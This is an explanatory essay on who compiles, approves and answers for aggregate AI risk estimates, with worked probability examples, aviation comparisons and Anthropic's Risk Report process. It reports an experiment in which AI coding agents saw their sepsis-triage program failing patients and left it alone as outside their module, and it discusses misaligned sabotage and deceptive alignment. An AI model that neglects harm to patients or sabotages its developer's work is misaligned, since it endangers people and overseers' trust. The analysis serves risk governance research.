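# Who owns the aggregate risk estimate when AI safety work is split across teams

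## What an aggregate risk estimate is, and what it means to own one

An aggregate risk estimate is a judgement, in numbers or words, of the total risk that remains from a system, or from all of a company's activities, with all safeguards in place. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) split the work behind this estimate among several teams. Suppose four teams report in the week before a release. The evaluators say the model gives a novice only modest help towards a biological weapon. The safeguards team says its filters stop nearly all dangerous requests. The alignment team has found no sign that the model would cause serious harm of its own accord, and the security team thinks theft of the model is unlikely. Each team considers its own part of the risk acceptable, but nobody has yet judged whether the total is acceptable, and the company can release the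 model without that judgement.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time. Rules for combining several risks, and for deciding whether the combination is acceptable, are "often absent or left implicit".

### How a developer divides the work

Team names differ between companies, but the sequence of work is roughly the same. It starts with threat models, which are specific accounts of how a system could lead to harm, naming the actor, the route and the outcome. Evaluators use them to list the abilities to look for, then run capability evaluations to test whether the AI model has them. The results go to the people who build safeguards, such as output filters and limits on access. Red-teamers then try to break those safeguards. They return the failures to the builders for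 repair and pass on what they learned about how often the safeguards fail.

Alignment researchers separately study whether the model would do harm without any human asking it to. Security staff protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The safeguards team depends on security staff more than an organisation chart might show, because a thief who steals the weights can run the model without any filters. Executives then decide whether to release the model, usually with advice from inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, a cross-functional group of leaders recommends safeguards.

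Anthropic sorts the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap under security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and acknowledges that many of them require people to coordinate "across reporting lines". It also splits research across teams. The Frontier Red Team studies cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, and Alignment is a separate team. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the Safeguards team runs its own tests with external experts on topics in the company's usage policy, and independent organisations do further testing.

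OpenAI puts more of this work in one team, Safety Systems, which covers evaluations, safeguards, red-teaming and deployment decisions, but there are still hand-offs. OpenAI's job advertisement *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* describes someone who works with evaluators to make sure that the tests cover the severe risks, and with the leads for biology and cybersecurity to "size the remaining risk" once safeguards exist. Quartz reported that OpenAI was also hiring a Head of Preparedness, who would coordinate evaluations, threat models and mitigations. Advertisements and public web pages show how a company intends the work to be done, which may differ from what happens when a release is rushed.

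### What the total is a total of

Each team produces component estimates, which are findings about one part of the risk, such as a capability, a safeguard's failure rate or a single route to harm. Risk managers call combining these estimates aggregation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *risk aggregation* gives the purpose as "a more complete understanding of the overall risk".

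The quantity to combine is residual risk, which NIST's *residual risk* entry defines as the portion remaining after security measures. Inherent risk is the level before any mitigation. Many AI developers also use marginal risk, which is how much a model adds relative to a baseline, such as a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a moving baseline can hide a rising total, because each release can look fine in comparison while adding a little to the absolute level.

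In cybersecurity, threat modelling means listing the threats *to* a system, but in frontier AI it often means listing the threats *from* the system to everyone else. A security team and a misuse team can therefore each submit a "threat model" but describe different things, and whoever combines the two has to notice the difference.

An aggregate risk estimate can be expressed in numbers or in words. Some industries use numbers. Ziosi and colleagues cite the UK nuclear sector, which treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies more often use words. Anthropic has described the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its models as "very low (though not negligible)". This is an estimate of residual risk, but it covers only one category of harm.

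There are reasonable arguments against combining all the risks into a single figure. A cyberattack's economic cost, deaths from a pathogen and the slow erosion of public trust have no obvious common unit, and a score that blends them can seem more precise than it is. One alternative is a veto, under which any single unacceptable risk blocks the release. A veto doesn't need a common unit, but it doesn't help when each risk is acceptable on its own and the combination may not be. Someone still has to judge the combined risk, even if they express that judgement in a paragraph instead of a number.

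The document best suited to carry that judgement is a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has four parts:

- objectives, which state what "safe enough" means. Their illustration treats as unacceptable a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths;
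- arguments that the system meets the objectives;
- evidence for the arguments, such as evaluation results and red-team reports;
- scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, including who has access and which safeguards are running.

A safety case includes an argument that the test results are enough, so a folder of results alone does not qualify. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until that argument persuades them otherwise. This makes a safety case a natural place for an aggregate risk estimate, but does not guarantee that it contains one. Ziosi and colleagues note that the few AI developers who have begun to use safety cases apply them to partial or specific risks, so a company could have four sound safety cases and still have no estimate of its total risk. Critics in older industries add that a safety case can create false assurance, since a good one is hard to write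 and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well the method works, although most practitioners consider it effective.

### Three jobs that go by the name of ownership

People in companies say that someone "owns" a risk estimate and can mean at least three things by it.

Compiling means collecting the component estimates, checking that they fit together and writing down a total. Approving means accepting it on the company's behalf, with the power to stop the release if the total is too high. Answering means accounting for the estimate afterwards, to a board, a regulator or the public, and bearing some consequence if it was wrong.

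OpenAI's threat modeler advertisement says the person hired will "own" its "holistic approach to identifying, modeling, and forecasting frontier risks". The listed duties are analysis, explanation and connecting other people's work, and they don't include the power to hold up a release. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Safety* describes a related job, which involves combining input from research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff and ensuring that all the risks are properly monitored, mitigated or resolved. OpenAI's *Technical Program Manager, Safety Systems Engineering* mentions tracking "risk tables". Compiling this information is important, but a person can do it well and have no say in what the company does with the result.

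Risk managers use a stricter term, "risk owner". ISO's *Risk management* (2021), a draft of the international vocabulary standard, defines it as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". On that definition, the owner approves the aggregate estimate and answers for it, but someone else may compile it.

Suppose the four-team company from the start does produce an aggregate risk estimate. A program manager compiles it from the teams' reports, and the chief executive reads a one-page summary and approves. Eight months later someone uses the model in an attack, and the head of safety has to explain the estimate to a parliamentary committee. Someone holds each of the three jobs, but the head of safety never had the power to withhold approval, and the chief executive, who did, knew the estimate only from the summary.

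Suppose there is no program manager. Each team fills in its own row of a shared table, and the release meeting checks that every row reads "acceptable". The evaluators wrote "acceptable" because they expected the filters to catch most misuse. The safeguards team accepted a few leaks because the evaluators had judged the model's help to be modest. Neither row records that the team was relying on the other. Nobody estimated the total risk, so the meeting had no such estimate to approve. After the attack, each team can truthfully show that it did what its row required.

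One reason to split the jobs is that a person who both compiles and approves an estimate is reviewing their own work. In the internal process that Buhl and colleagues sketch, a dedicated team produces the safety case, an internal review team evaluates and approves it, and leadership makes the decision. Splitting the jobs becomes a problem when nobody holds one of them, or when someone is accountable but lacks authority. A better method of calculating the total would not fix either problem.

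### Why a job can end up with nobody

Social psychologists call one way this happens diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each person to do less when others could also act. John Darley and Bibb Latané described it in 1968, in an experiment where participants heard what seemed to be another person having a seizure. *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, reports that 85% of participants intervened when they believed they were alone with the victim, against 31% when they believed four others could hear. The post applies the idea to five teams launching an AI feature, where each team ships its piece on time but nobody watches the quality of the whole. The example is recognisable, but it is only an illustration, and strangers overhearing a seizure are in a quite different situation from teams reviewing a release.

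*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) reports a controlled test that is closer to the division of technical work, with AI agents in place of people. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task. Shen, Zhu and colleagues had already found across 12 tasks that teams of agents behave less ethically than single models (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues wanted to learn why.

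The researchers gave the same job either to one agent or to a team of nine running on the same model. The job was to write a program that decides whether to treat or discharge intensive-care patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a project manager divided the job into eight modules and assigned each to a coder, and the coders could not message one another. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers scored the finished program on 100 more, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

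The instructions told the agents to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals. Catching 95% means treating at least 27 of the 28 sepsis patients, which costs $108,000, or $1,080 a patient across all hundred, before counting any discharges. The agents therefore had to trade one goal off against the other. The share of cases caught served as the safety score. The researchers ran each combination of model and team structure about 30 times, on five of Anthropic's Claude models.

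Teams scored lower than single agents on all five models. The gap was 59 percentage points on Mythos Preview (the most capable model), 36 on Opus 4.7 and 35 on Opus 4.6. It was about 1 and 5 points on the two less capable models.

Another model then read the transcripts and recorded, for each run, whether any agent had tested the assembled program on real data, whether any had seen it failing patients, and whether any had tried to fix the failure. It had to support each yes with a quotation. Teams on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. With all five models pooled, single agents scored 24 points above teams, and the difference shrank to about 4 points once the researchers controlled for the three behaviours. Some agents saw the failure and left it alone because it lay outside their module.

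The attempted remedies are most relevant to ownership. Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling *every* coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better.

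| Change to the team | Gain in sepsis cases caught, all five models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically distinguishable from zero) |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 |
| One designated safety lead | 26.4 |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 |

Despite the averages, the lead alone made no difference on Opus 4.1, the oldest of the models. The written specification seems to have worked differently from the lead, since it did not make agents test more often or find more failures. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious within their own modules.

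A second programming task, a news recommender that had to balance readership against misinformation, gave weaker support. Teams again scored worse, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models, but testing, discovery and repair explained little of the difference. A safety lead alone barely helped on average, though the lead and the specification together still helped. On consulting proposals written with Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's score above the single agent's.

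The researchers assigned the team structures at random, so the structures caused the differences in score. It is less certain that diffusion of responsibility explains those differences, because the researchers only observed who tested and who fixed. All the models came from one company, which also employs two of the paper's four authors.

The experiment is useful to human organisations mainly because it holds competence and motive constant. Every agent in a team ran on the same model as the lone agent it was compared with, and none had a career or budget to protect or a rival department to compete with. Dividing the work was therefore enough to produce the gap on the sepsis task. A company could not test this on its own staff, because it would have to launch the same product 30 times under each of several organisation charts.

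The size of the effect does not carry over to a developer's employees. Developers train these models to follow instructions closely, so a coder told to build one module has reason to stay inside it. Employees talk informally, remember the last incident and worry about blame, and any of these could narrow or widen the gap. The coders' job was also to build, whereas a developer's safety teams are there to check and may neglect only what falls between them. No agent faced consequences after a run ended, so the experiment did not test whether people estimate more carefully when they will have to answer for the estimate later. The result is still relevant to compiling and approving an estimate, because the safety lead was responsible for the whole and had the authority to change it.

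## How component estimates are combined, with a worked example

The person responsible for the overall risk estimate still needs a method for combining separate findings. Safety engineers break the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims that teams can support with evidence. They then use the doubt about each smaller claim to work out how much doubt remains about the main claim.

### From a top claim to evidence, and back

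Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did this for part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The top claim is that deploying the AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It rests on the claims that the model would not help attackers with conventional attacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Evaluators cannot test a model on attacks that nobody has thought of, so the claim about novel attacks relies on the developer's plan to detect such an attack and take the model offline within seven days. The plan allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to switch the model off.

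Each of these claims rests on evidence, such as a successful test of the shutdown procedure, and a reason to believe that the evidence supports the claim. The test is good evidence only if the company would follow the same procedure in a real emergency, and it might not. Safety engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, and they look for defeaters before they rely on the case.

Confidence in a claim is different from the risk it describes. In Barrett and colleagues' weather analogy, a listener can be 95% confident in the claim "sunny tomorrow" if such forecasts prove right 19 times out of 20. Similarly, a developer could claim that the yearly risk is under 0.25% and be 80% confident of that. Developers can often raise their confidence by making a weaker claim, so a decision-maker needs both figures.

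The seven-day claim has seven supporting parts (three pieces of evidence and four reasons), and it holds only if all of them do. Barrett and colleagues tried two ways of combining confidence in the parts. The product method multiplies the confidence levels together. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts and subtracts the result from 100%. With illustrative confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% in the evidence, the product method gave about 20%. The sum of doubts came to more than 100%, which left no confidence at all. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part under either method:

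0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95, and 7 × 0.7% ≈ 5%

That applies to one small fragment of a safety case. Barrett and colleagues expect such high confidence to be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future.

The product method assumes that the claims are independent, but detection, updating and shutdown may depend on the same team and budget. In that case the claims tend to hold or fail together, and multiplying understates confidence in the whole. Summing the doubts gives a safe minimum for confidence whether or not the claims are independent, because overlap between doubts can only make the combined doubt smaller. With both methods, every extra claim lowers the result, so a thorough case can score worse than a sketchy one. Bloomfield and Rushby, who proposed both methods, allow engineers to adjust for this by hand and recommend the calculations mainly for less critical systems.

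Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise how AI researchers divide up safety cases. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and testing is one step among many. AI safety cases, in their view, mostly argue that a finished model did nothing dangerous in tests. They also object to proposals for a separate case for each stage, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others.

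Their alternative starts from a single goal, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and breaks it down by hazardous event. Two example events are the system helping someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. Each event has controls and evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. The risk owner decides whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. The worked example is an argument rather than a calculation, so it includes the total risk but doesn't put a number on it.

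### Rules for combining risks

The risks themselves combine by a few rules, most of them standard in the probabilistic risk assessments that nuclear engineers and NASA use.

- Add the probabilities of separate routes to the same harm. The sum is an upper bound on the chance of harm by any of those routes, because it counts twice the cases in which two routes both lead to harm.
- Multiply the probabilities along a chain of steps that must all succeed. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps succeeded.
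- Multiply the miss rates of safeguards only if the safeguards fail independently. Otherwise, the relevant figure for a later safeguard is the share it misses of whatever got past the earlier ones.
- Leave a term for routes that nobody listed.

### A worked example

The company and figures in this example are fictional. The company wants to know the chance that its new model will contribute to a catastrophe in the next year, and all its teams use the same definition of catastrophe.

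The evaluators estimate the risk from misuse at 2% a year without safeguards. The safeguards team finds that its filters stop 95% of misuse, which reduces this risk to 2% × 5% = 0.1%. The alignment team estimates a 0.1% chance that the model causes a catastrophe on its own. The security team estimates a 2% chance that someone steals the weights and, if that happens, a 10% chance that the thief causes a catastrophe, so the risk from theft is 2% × 10% = 0.2%.

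The company allows a release if the risk is "very low", which it defines as under 0.25% a year.

| Route to catastrophe | Risk per year, as the teams report it | Risk per year if a tenth of misuse bypasses the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 0.10% | 0.29% |
| Misaligned action | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Stolen weights | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Total | 0.40% | 0.59% |

By the teams' figures, each component risk is "very low" but the total is not, so a release meeting that checks the components one at a time would approve the model. Adding the component estimates overstates the total, but only negligibly at probabilities this small. If the three routes are independent, the exact total is 0.3995%.

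The last column changes one assumption. Suppose a tenth of the misuse risk comes through a channel that the filters don't cover, such as a partner's product that connects to the model directly. That 0.2% isn't reduced at all. The filters still stop 95% of the other 1.8%, leaving 0.09%, so the total misuse risk is 0.29%, which is no longer "very low" even on its own. The safeguards team's 95% is still correct for the traffic that goes through its filters. Whoever compiles the total has to ask how much traffic bypasses them, and neither the evaluators nor the safeguards team may consider that their job.

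Suppose next that the company closes this gap and adds another filter. The existing filter checks users' requests and misses 5% of dangerous ones. The new one checks the model's answers and also misses 5% in its own tests. If the two fail independently, together they miss 5% × 5% = 0.25% of dangerous exchanges, which happens to equal the company's limit. But if the company trained both filters on the same examples of misuse, the answer filter may miss half of what the request filter missed. Together they then miss 5% × 50% = 2.5%, ten times as much. Separate tests of the two filters cannot distinguish these cases, because each filter misses 5% either way. The company has to test the answer filter on exchanges that got past the request filter.

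The shared training examples are a common cause, meaning one fault or false assumption that defeats several safeguards or estimates at once. Safeguards that back each other up are more likely to fail together if they share a weakness. The effect on a safety case is the opposite, because its claims all have to hold and are more likely to do so if they share a strength.

A common cause can also affect all the estimates in a total. The routes don't have to be independent for their estimates to be added, but each estimate has to be right. If the tests understated what the model can do, the estimates for misuse, misaligned action and theft could all be too low. If each should have been twice as high, the correct total would be 0.8%. Barrett and colleagues include this kind of problem in a checklist for developers, under which they check whether the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible.

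The 0.4% covers only the three routes on the list, so it is not an upper bound on the company's total risk. Leaving out the risk from other routes has the same effect as setting it to zero. The checklist has an entry for "unknown unknowns", which suggests acknowledging them and planning to monitor for unforeseen risks. Barrett and colleagues admit that monitoring is itself uncertain, since nobody can be sure of detecting something they cannot describe. There is no good way to measure the risk from unlisted routes, but a company could make a rough estimate from the share of past incidents that came by routes not on its list.

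### Why word ratings cannot be added

Many risk estimates are given in words. Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts numerical ranges, ratings such as "moderate" or "critical", and combinations such as "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high".

Words like these rank risks without showing how far apart they are, so we can't tell from the word "low" whether three low risks add up to a low risk or a medium one. In the example, "very low" is defined, but it covers everything from zero to 0.25%. Three such ratings could add up to anything from almost nothing to almost 0.75%, or three times the limit. The teams had more precise figures but discarded them when they wrote down the ratings.

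Ratings from different teams may not measure the same thing. An evaluator may use "low" to describe how much help the model gives, while a security engineer uses it to describe the probability of theft. Risk managers can combine ratings using methods such as index scores and grids of likelihood against consequence. These methods assign values to the words or set rules for combining them in advance, for example that three "low" ratings count as "medium", so whoever sets those values or rules is already making a judgement about the total.

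### Civil aviation starts from the total

Aviation regulators work in the opposite direction, from an acceptable total down to the parts. *System Design and Analysis*, guidance from the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), an older group of European regulators, gives the reasoning. Historically, operational and airframe-related causes led to about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these accidents came from problems with aircraft systems. The regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, which allowed one serious accident from system failures per ten million flight hours.

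They then had the same difficulty as the fictional company. Nobody could say whether a design met the target until someone had analysed all the aircraft's systems together. To get round this, the regulators assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about a hundred potential failure conditions that would prevent it from continuing to fly and landing safely. They divided the target equally among them:

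1 in 10,000,000 per flight hour ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

A team working on one system can check its own failure conditions against the one-in-a-billion limit without waiting for the other teams, because that limit already allows for the total risk. The 0.25% limit in the worked example does not. To keep its total risk under 0.25%, the company could allot each of the three routes a third of that, about 0.083%, but all three component estimates would exceed that limit.

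The weak point is the assumption that a design has a hundred such failure conditions. If it had 300, each exactly at its limit, every team would comply and the total would be three times the target. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the one-in-a-billion figure in the same way, and adds that the EU's aviation safety agency plans to apply it to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. If those aircraft have more or fewer than a hundred such conditions, the same limit will imply a different total.

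Aviation regulators also don't rely on the arithmetic alone. Under JAA guidance, engineers should assume that any single component can fail, however unlikely, and design the aircraft to survive it. The guidance also warns of common causes that could disable several systems together, such as engine fragments, a local fire, a loss of power and human error. The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance, replaced a 1988 version and has a section on common causes.

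One similar proposal for AI, *CENTRY* (2026), sets a total risk budget and divides it among datasets, hardware and models. It points out that meeting the total does not prove that every component is within its limit, because one component can exceed its limit while another stays well below its own. The aviation guidance has the reverse problem if its assumed count of one hundred is too low, because every component can then be within its limit while the total is too high. A company therefore has to check both the total and the individual components.

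The aviation method would be hard to apply to AI. Aviation regulators set the total using decades of accident records, and frontier AI has no comparable history of catastrophes. JAA guidance also does not apply its numerical method directly to software, on the grounds that engineers cannot feasibly count the errors left in it. It refers them to software development standards instead.

### A quantitative model of AI misuse

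Some researchers have nonetheless begun to put numbers on AI risk. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimated how much economic harm a highly capable model would add through cyberattacks. For each of ten types of attack, they multiplied three quantities:

expected harm per year = attempted attacks per year × probability of success × harm per success

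They did this with and without AI, took the differences and added them up. They then multiplied the total by a factor for how easily attackers can access the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an API (the interface that lets outside software use a model), lower for restricted access, and can be higher for openly published weights.

Anterola and colleagues based their figure for harm without AI on an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their main evidence on capability was a test in which models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Claude Mythos Preview completed the full attack in six of ten attempts. They calculated that public access to a model at that level would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year, about 73% of it from common, low-skill crime such as phishing.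 To bring the added harm down to $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

These figures are much less certain than they look. The success rates, attack volumes and access factors are the researchers' own assumptions, and they chose starting values for the ten attack types that would total $500 billion. They gave single values without ranges and left out any benefit from defenders using AI. If defenders could prevent half of the added low-skill crime, the total would fall to $43.1 billion.

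Adding the attack types together is another simplification, because they partly overlap. For example, criminals can use stolen passwords to launch a ransomware attack. Anterola and colleagues say a mature risk model should represent such links explicitly. They firmly defend only one conclusion, that public access to the AI model in question would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This holds even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion.

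Multiplication also makes results sensitive to small changes. In an illustrative ransomware chain, Anterola and colleagues varied the success rates of just two steps within plausible ranges, and the probability that the whole attack would succeed moved from about 5% to about 12%. They also described the chain of steps for biological weapons but judged the evidence too thin for a number, so a developer that adopted their method would have a figure only for cyberattacks.

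Their structure draws on earlier work by SaferAI, a research organisation, which relied more on outside experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine attack scenarios. Of 43 cybersecurity specialists invited, nine estimated how AI would change one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. They gave ranges as well as best guesses, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model play several experts, and a human specialist reviewed the answers.

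Murray and colleagues then ran a simulation that drew thousands of possible values from those ranges. Each run used only one expert's values, so that a pessimist's estimates stayed together. In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of autumn 2025 than without AI. For the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increases were much larger than the language model's, in places more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

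### Whether a single total is worth having

Different harms have no common unit, and a single figure can seem more precise than it is. Ziosi and colleagues see a particular danger in using such figures to compare different kinds of harm or to allocate resources. Even individual risks can be hard to measure. Loss of control over an AI system has no historical record from which to estimate a probability, and discrimination and human rights violations are hard to quantify at all. A single score might also lead decision-makers to stop asking about the many ways harm could happen.

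The problem is worst for the largest harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of causing one would make a release's estimated risk infinite. The calculation would then rule out every release, however safe. British safety regulation avoids this by requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a risk owner accept a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

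The first reason to calculate a total is that risks add up across components, which the fictional company would have missed by checking one component at a time. Risk also adds up over time. At a constant 0.4% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is about 3.9%.

A total also shows where effort would help most. The fictional company's proposed second filter would cut its total risk by 0.095 percentage points if the filters fail independently, but only by 0.05 if they share a weakness. Halving the risk of theft would cut the total by 0.1 points in either case. A safeguards team that looked only at misuse would see a large improvement from the filter and have no reason to suggest giving the money to the security team.

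Ziosi and colleagues mention an established principle that a new risk may be acceptable if the organisation achieves an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. But the people who bear the new risk may not be the ones who benefit from the reduction, which is a good reason to limit the risk from each component as well as the total.

The same disagreement affects the thresholds companies use for release decisions. Most current safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which require more safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Murray and colleagues object that a developer using these thresholds never measures the risk, so the developer cannot tell how much a safeguard reduces the risk or whether the reduction is enough. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on their method, argues that numbers would let decision-makers set and enforce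 risk thresholds. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) likewise favours thresholds based on measurable probabilities and linked to harms, which could trigger a halt to development or a restriction on deployment. Murray and colleagues add that experts can pinpoint their disagreements much more easily when an estimate is published as a number rather than a word.

A useful total doesn't have to blend different kinds of harm into one score, which is the approach most open to the objection about incomparable harms. The worked example adds only probabilities of the same event, so no one has to decide how many stolen dollars equal a death. It leaves out discrimination and smaller cyberattacks, which the company would have to judge separately.

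False precision is harder to avoid, but reporting a range helps. If the 0.4% estimate could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true total is between about 0.13% and 1.2%. The company then can't tell whether it is within its 0.25% limit, and the person approving the release needs to know that.

Aviation regulators, who have used numerical targets for decades, also leave some things out of the calculation. The FAA excludes emergency lighting and the equipment that helps passengers get out of the aircraft, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the probabilities. Instead, it requires this equipment to have particular design features or demonstrated reliability. The exclusion is in the written guidance, so manufacturers know which risks the numerical target does not cover.

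## Anthropic: risk reports approved by two executives

Anthropic has no numerical risk target of the kind aviation regulators use, but it does require itself to assess its total risk. The requirement is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary set of rules for managing the most severe potential harms from AI. Since a rewrite in February 2026, the policy has obliged the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must analyse the residual risk from at least four threat models:

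- non-novel chemical and biological weapons, where people with basic technical training use a model to make weapons of a known kind;
- novel chemical and biological weapons, where a better-resourced team uses a model to develop new ones;
- misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with wide access inside an organisation sabotages its work and so makes a later catastrophe more likely;
- automated research and development (R&D), where models speed up research so much that they upset the balance of power or help AI systems with dangerous goals to cause a catastrophe.

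The policy then adds a one-sentence duty: "We will provide an overall risk assessment." It doesn't explain how to combine the four analyses or specify whether the result should be a number, a word or a paragraph. After that, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its work justify the risks.

This is version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current when Anthropic last updated the policy's web page on December 2.

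### Who drafts, who approves and who answers

| Step in the policy | Who does it | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risks and draft the report | Subject experts on the staff | Compiling |
| Criticise the draft | Colleagues, and usually some outside experts | Checking the compilers' work |
| Approve the report and decide what follows from it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Approving |
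| Share the decision, the report and the criticism with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Answering |

The policy has experts draft the report but does not name a person or team who must combine the four analyses. The biologists and the alignment researchers could therefore each finish their own chapter without anyone being responsible for estimating the total risk.

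Colleagues then comment on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The drafters may use these comments to improve the report but don't have to. The two executives who approve the report also receive the comments, so they can see objections that the drafters ignored.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any model development or deployment plans that depend on it. The officer is a staff member responsible for carrying out the policy, whose duties include approving development and deployment decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, making sure safety work has enough resources, and interpreting the policy where its meaning is unclear.

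The two approvers have the authority that ISO's definition of a risk owner requires. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, can hold models back. On November 30, 2026, he announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But he is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and the policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the two approvers.

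The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors, normally learn of the decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve the report only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. The policy uses that term for an argument that Anthropic's systems look relatively less risky given the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway.

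If the company concluded that systems like its own were dangerous, but that stopping alone would achieve little because competitors would carry on, the two executives could not approve the report on their own authority. They could approve it if the company concluded that the risk was low in absolute terms, even if that estimate was badly wrong. The rule therefore guards against using competitors as an excuse, but not against a mistaken estimate of the total risk. Since the officer interprets the policy, one of the two executives may also decide whether a case needs the Board's approval.

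Answering for the estimate is the least developed of the three jobs. Anthropic publishes the reports with some redactions, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and at least one Board member must receive any complaint about the officer. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. That check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that both executives approved a report without assessing whether their estimate was right.

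Each Risk Report must also review changes in safeguards since the previous report and whether certain decisions to use new models inside the company still appear reasonable. This comes closest to holding someone accountable for an earlier estimate. However, the same two executives approve the review of their own decisions, and the policy sets no consequences for having been wrong. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, calls the reports a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

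### From a pilot to a regular report

Anthropic has been trying to bring its risk evidence together since at least October 2024. That month's version of the policy introduced separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, because Anthropic expected that collecting the evidence would give decision-makers a fuller picture of the overall risk.

In 2025 Anthropic tried writing a complete argument about one risk, sabotage. Its summary of this pilot defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's misaligned actions, taken on its own initiative, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The pilot focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the work began. Anthropic considered the model's abilities, its behaviour and the safeguards around it, and concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible".

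The pilot separated writing from reviewing more clearly than the current policy requires. According to Anthropic's pilot report (2025), the authors completed their main draft on August 20 and sent it to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. Both could read the passages redacted from the public version, and both commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. The authors then revised the draft in response. Anthropic published the names of the authors and the internal reviewers.

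Version 3.4 requires "comprehensive internal feedback" but does not mention a Stress-Testing Team or assign the criticism to anyone in particular. A wide call for comments may find more errors than a small team would, but it can also leave every reader assuming that someone else has checked how the chapters fit together. Mutual review alone did not close the safety gap in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment.

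Anthropic made the pilot routine because one of its thresholds was getting hard to judge. Its policy at the time required a written case about misalignment risk only if a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. According to the policy's version history, staff did not think Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed it, but found it increasingly difficult to rule that out without subjective assessments. The company had therefore committed to writing a sabotage report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the one for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026.

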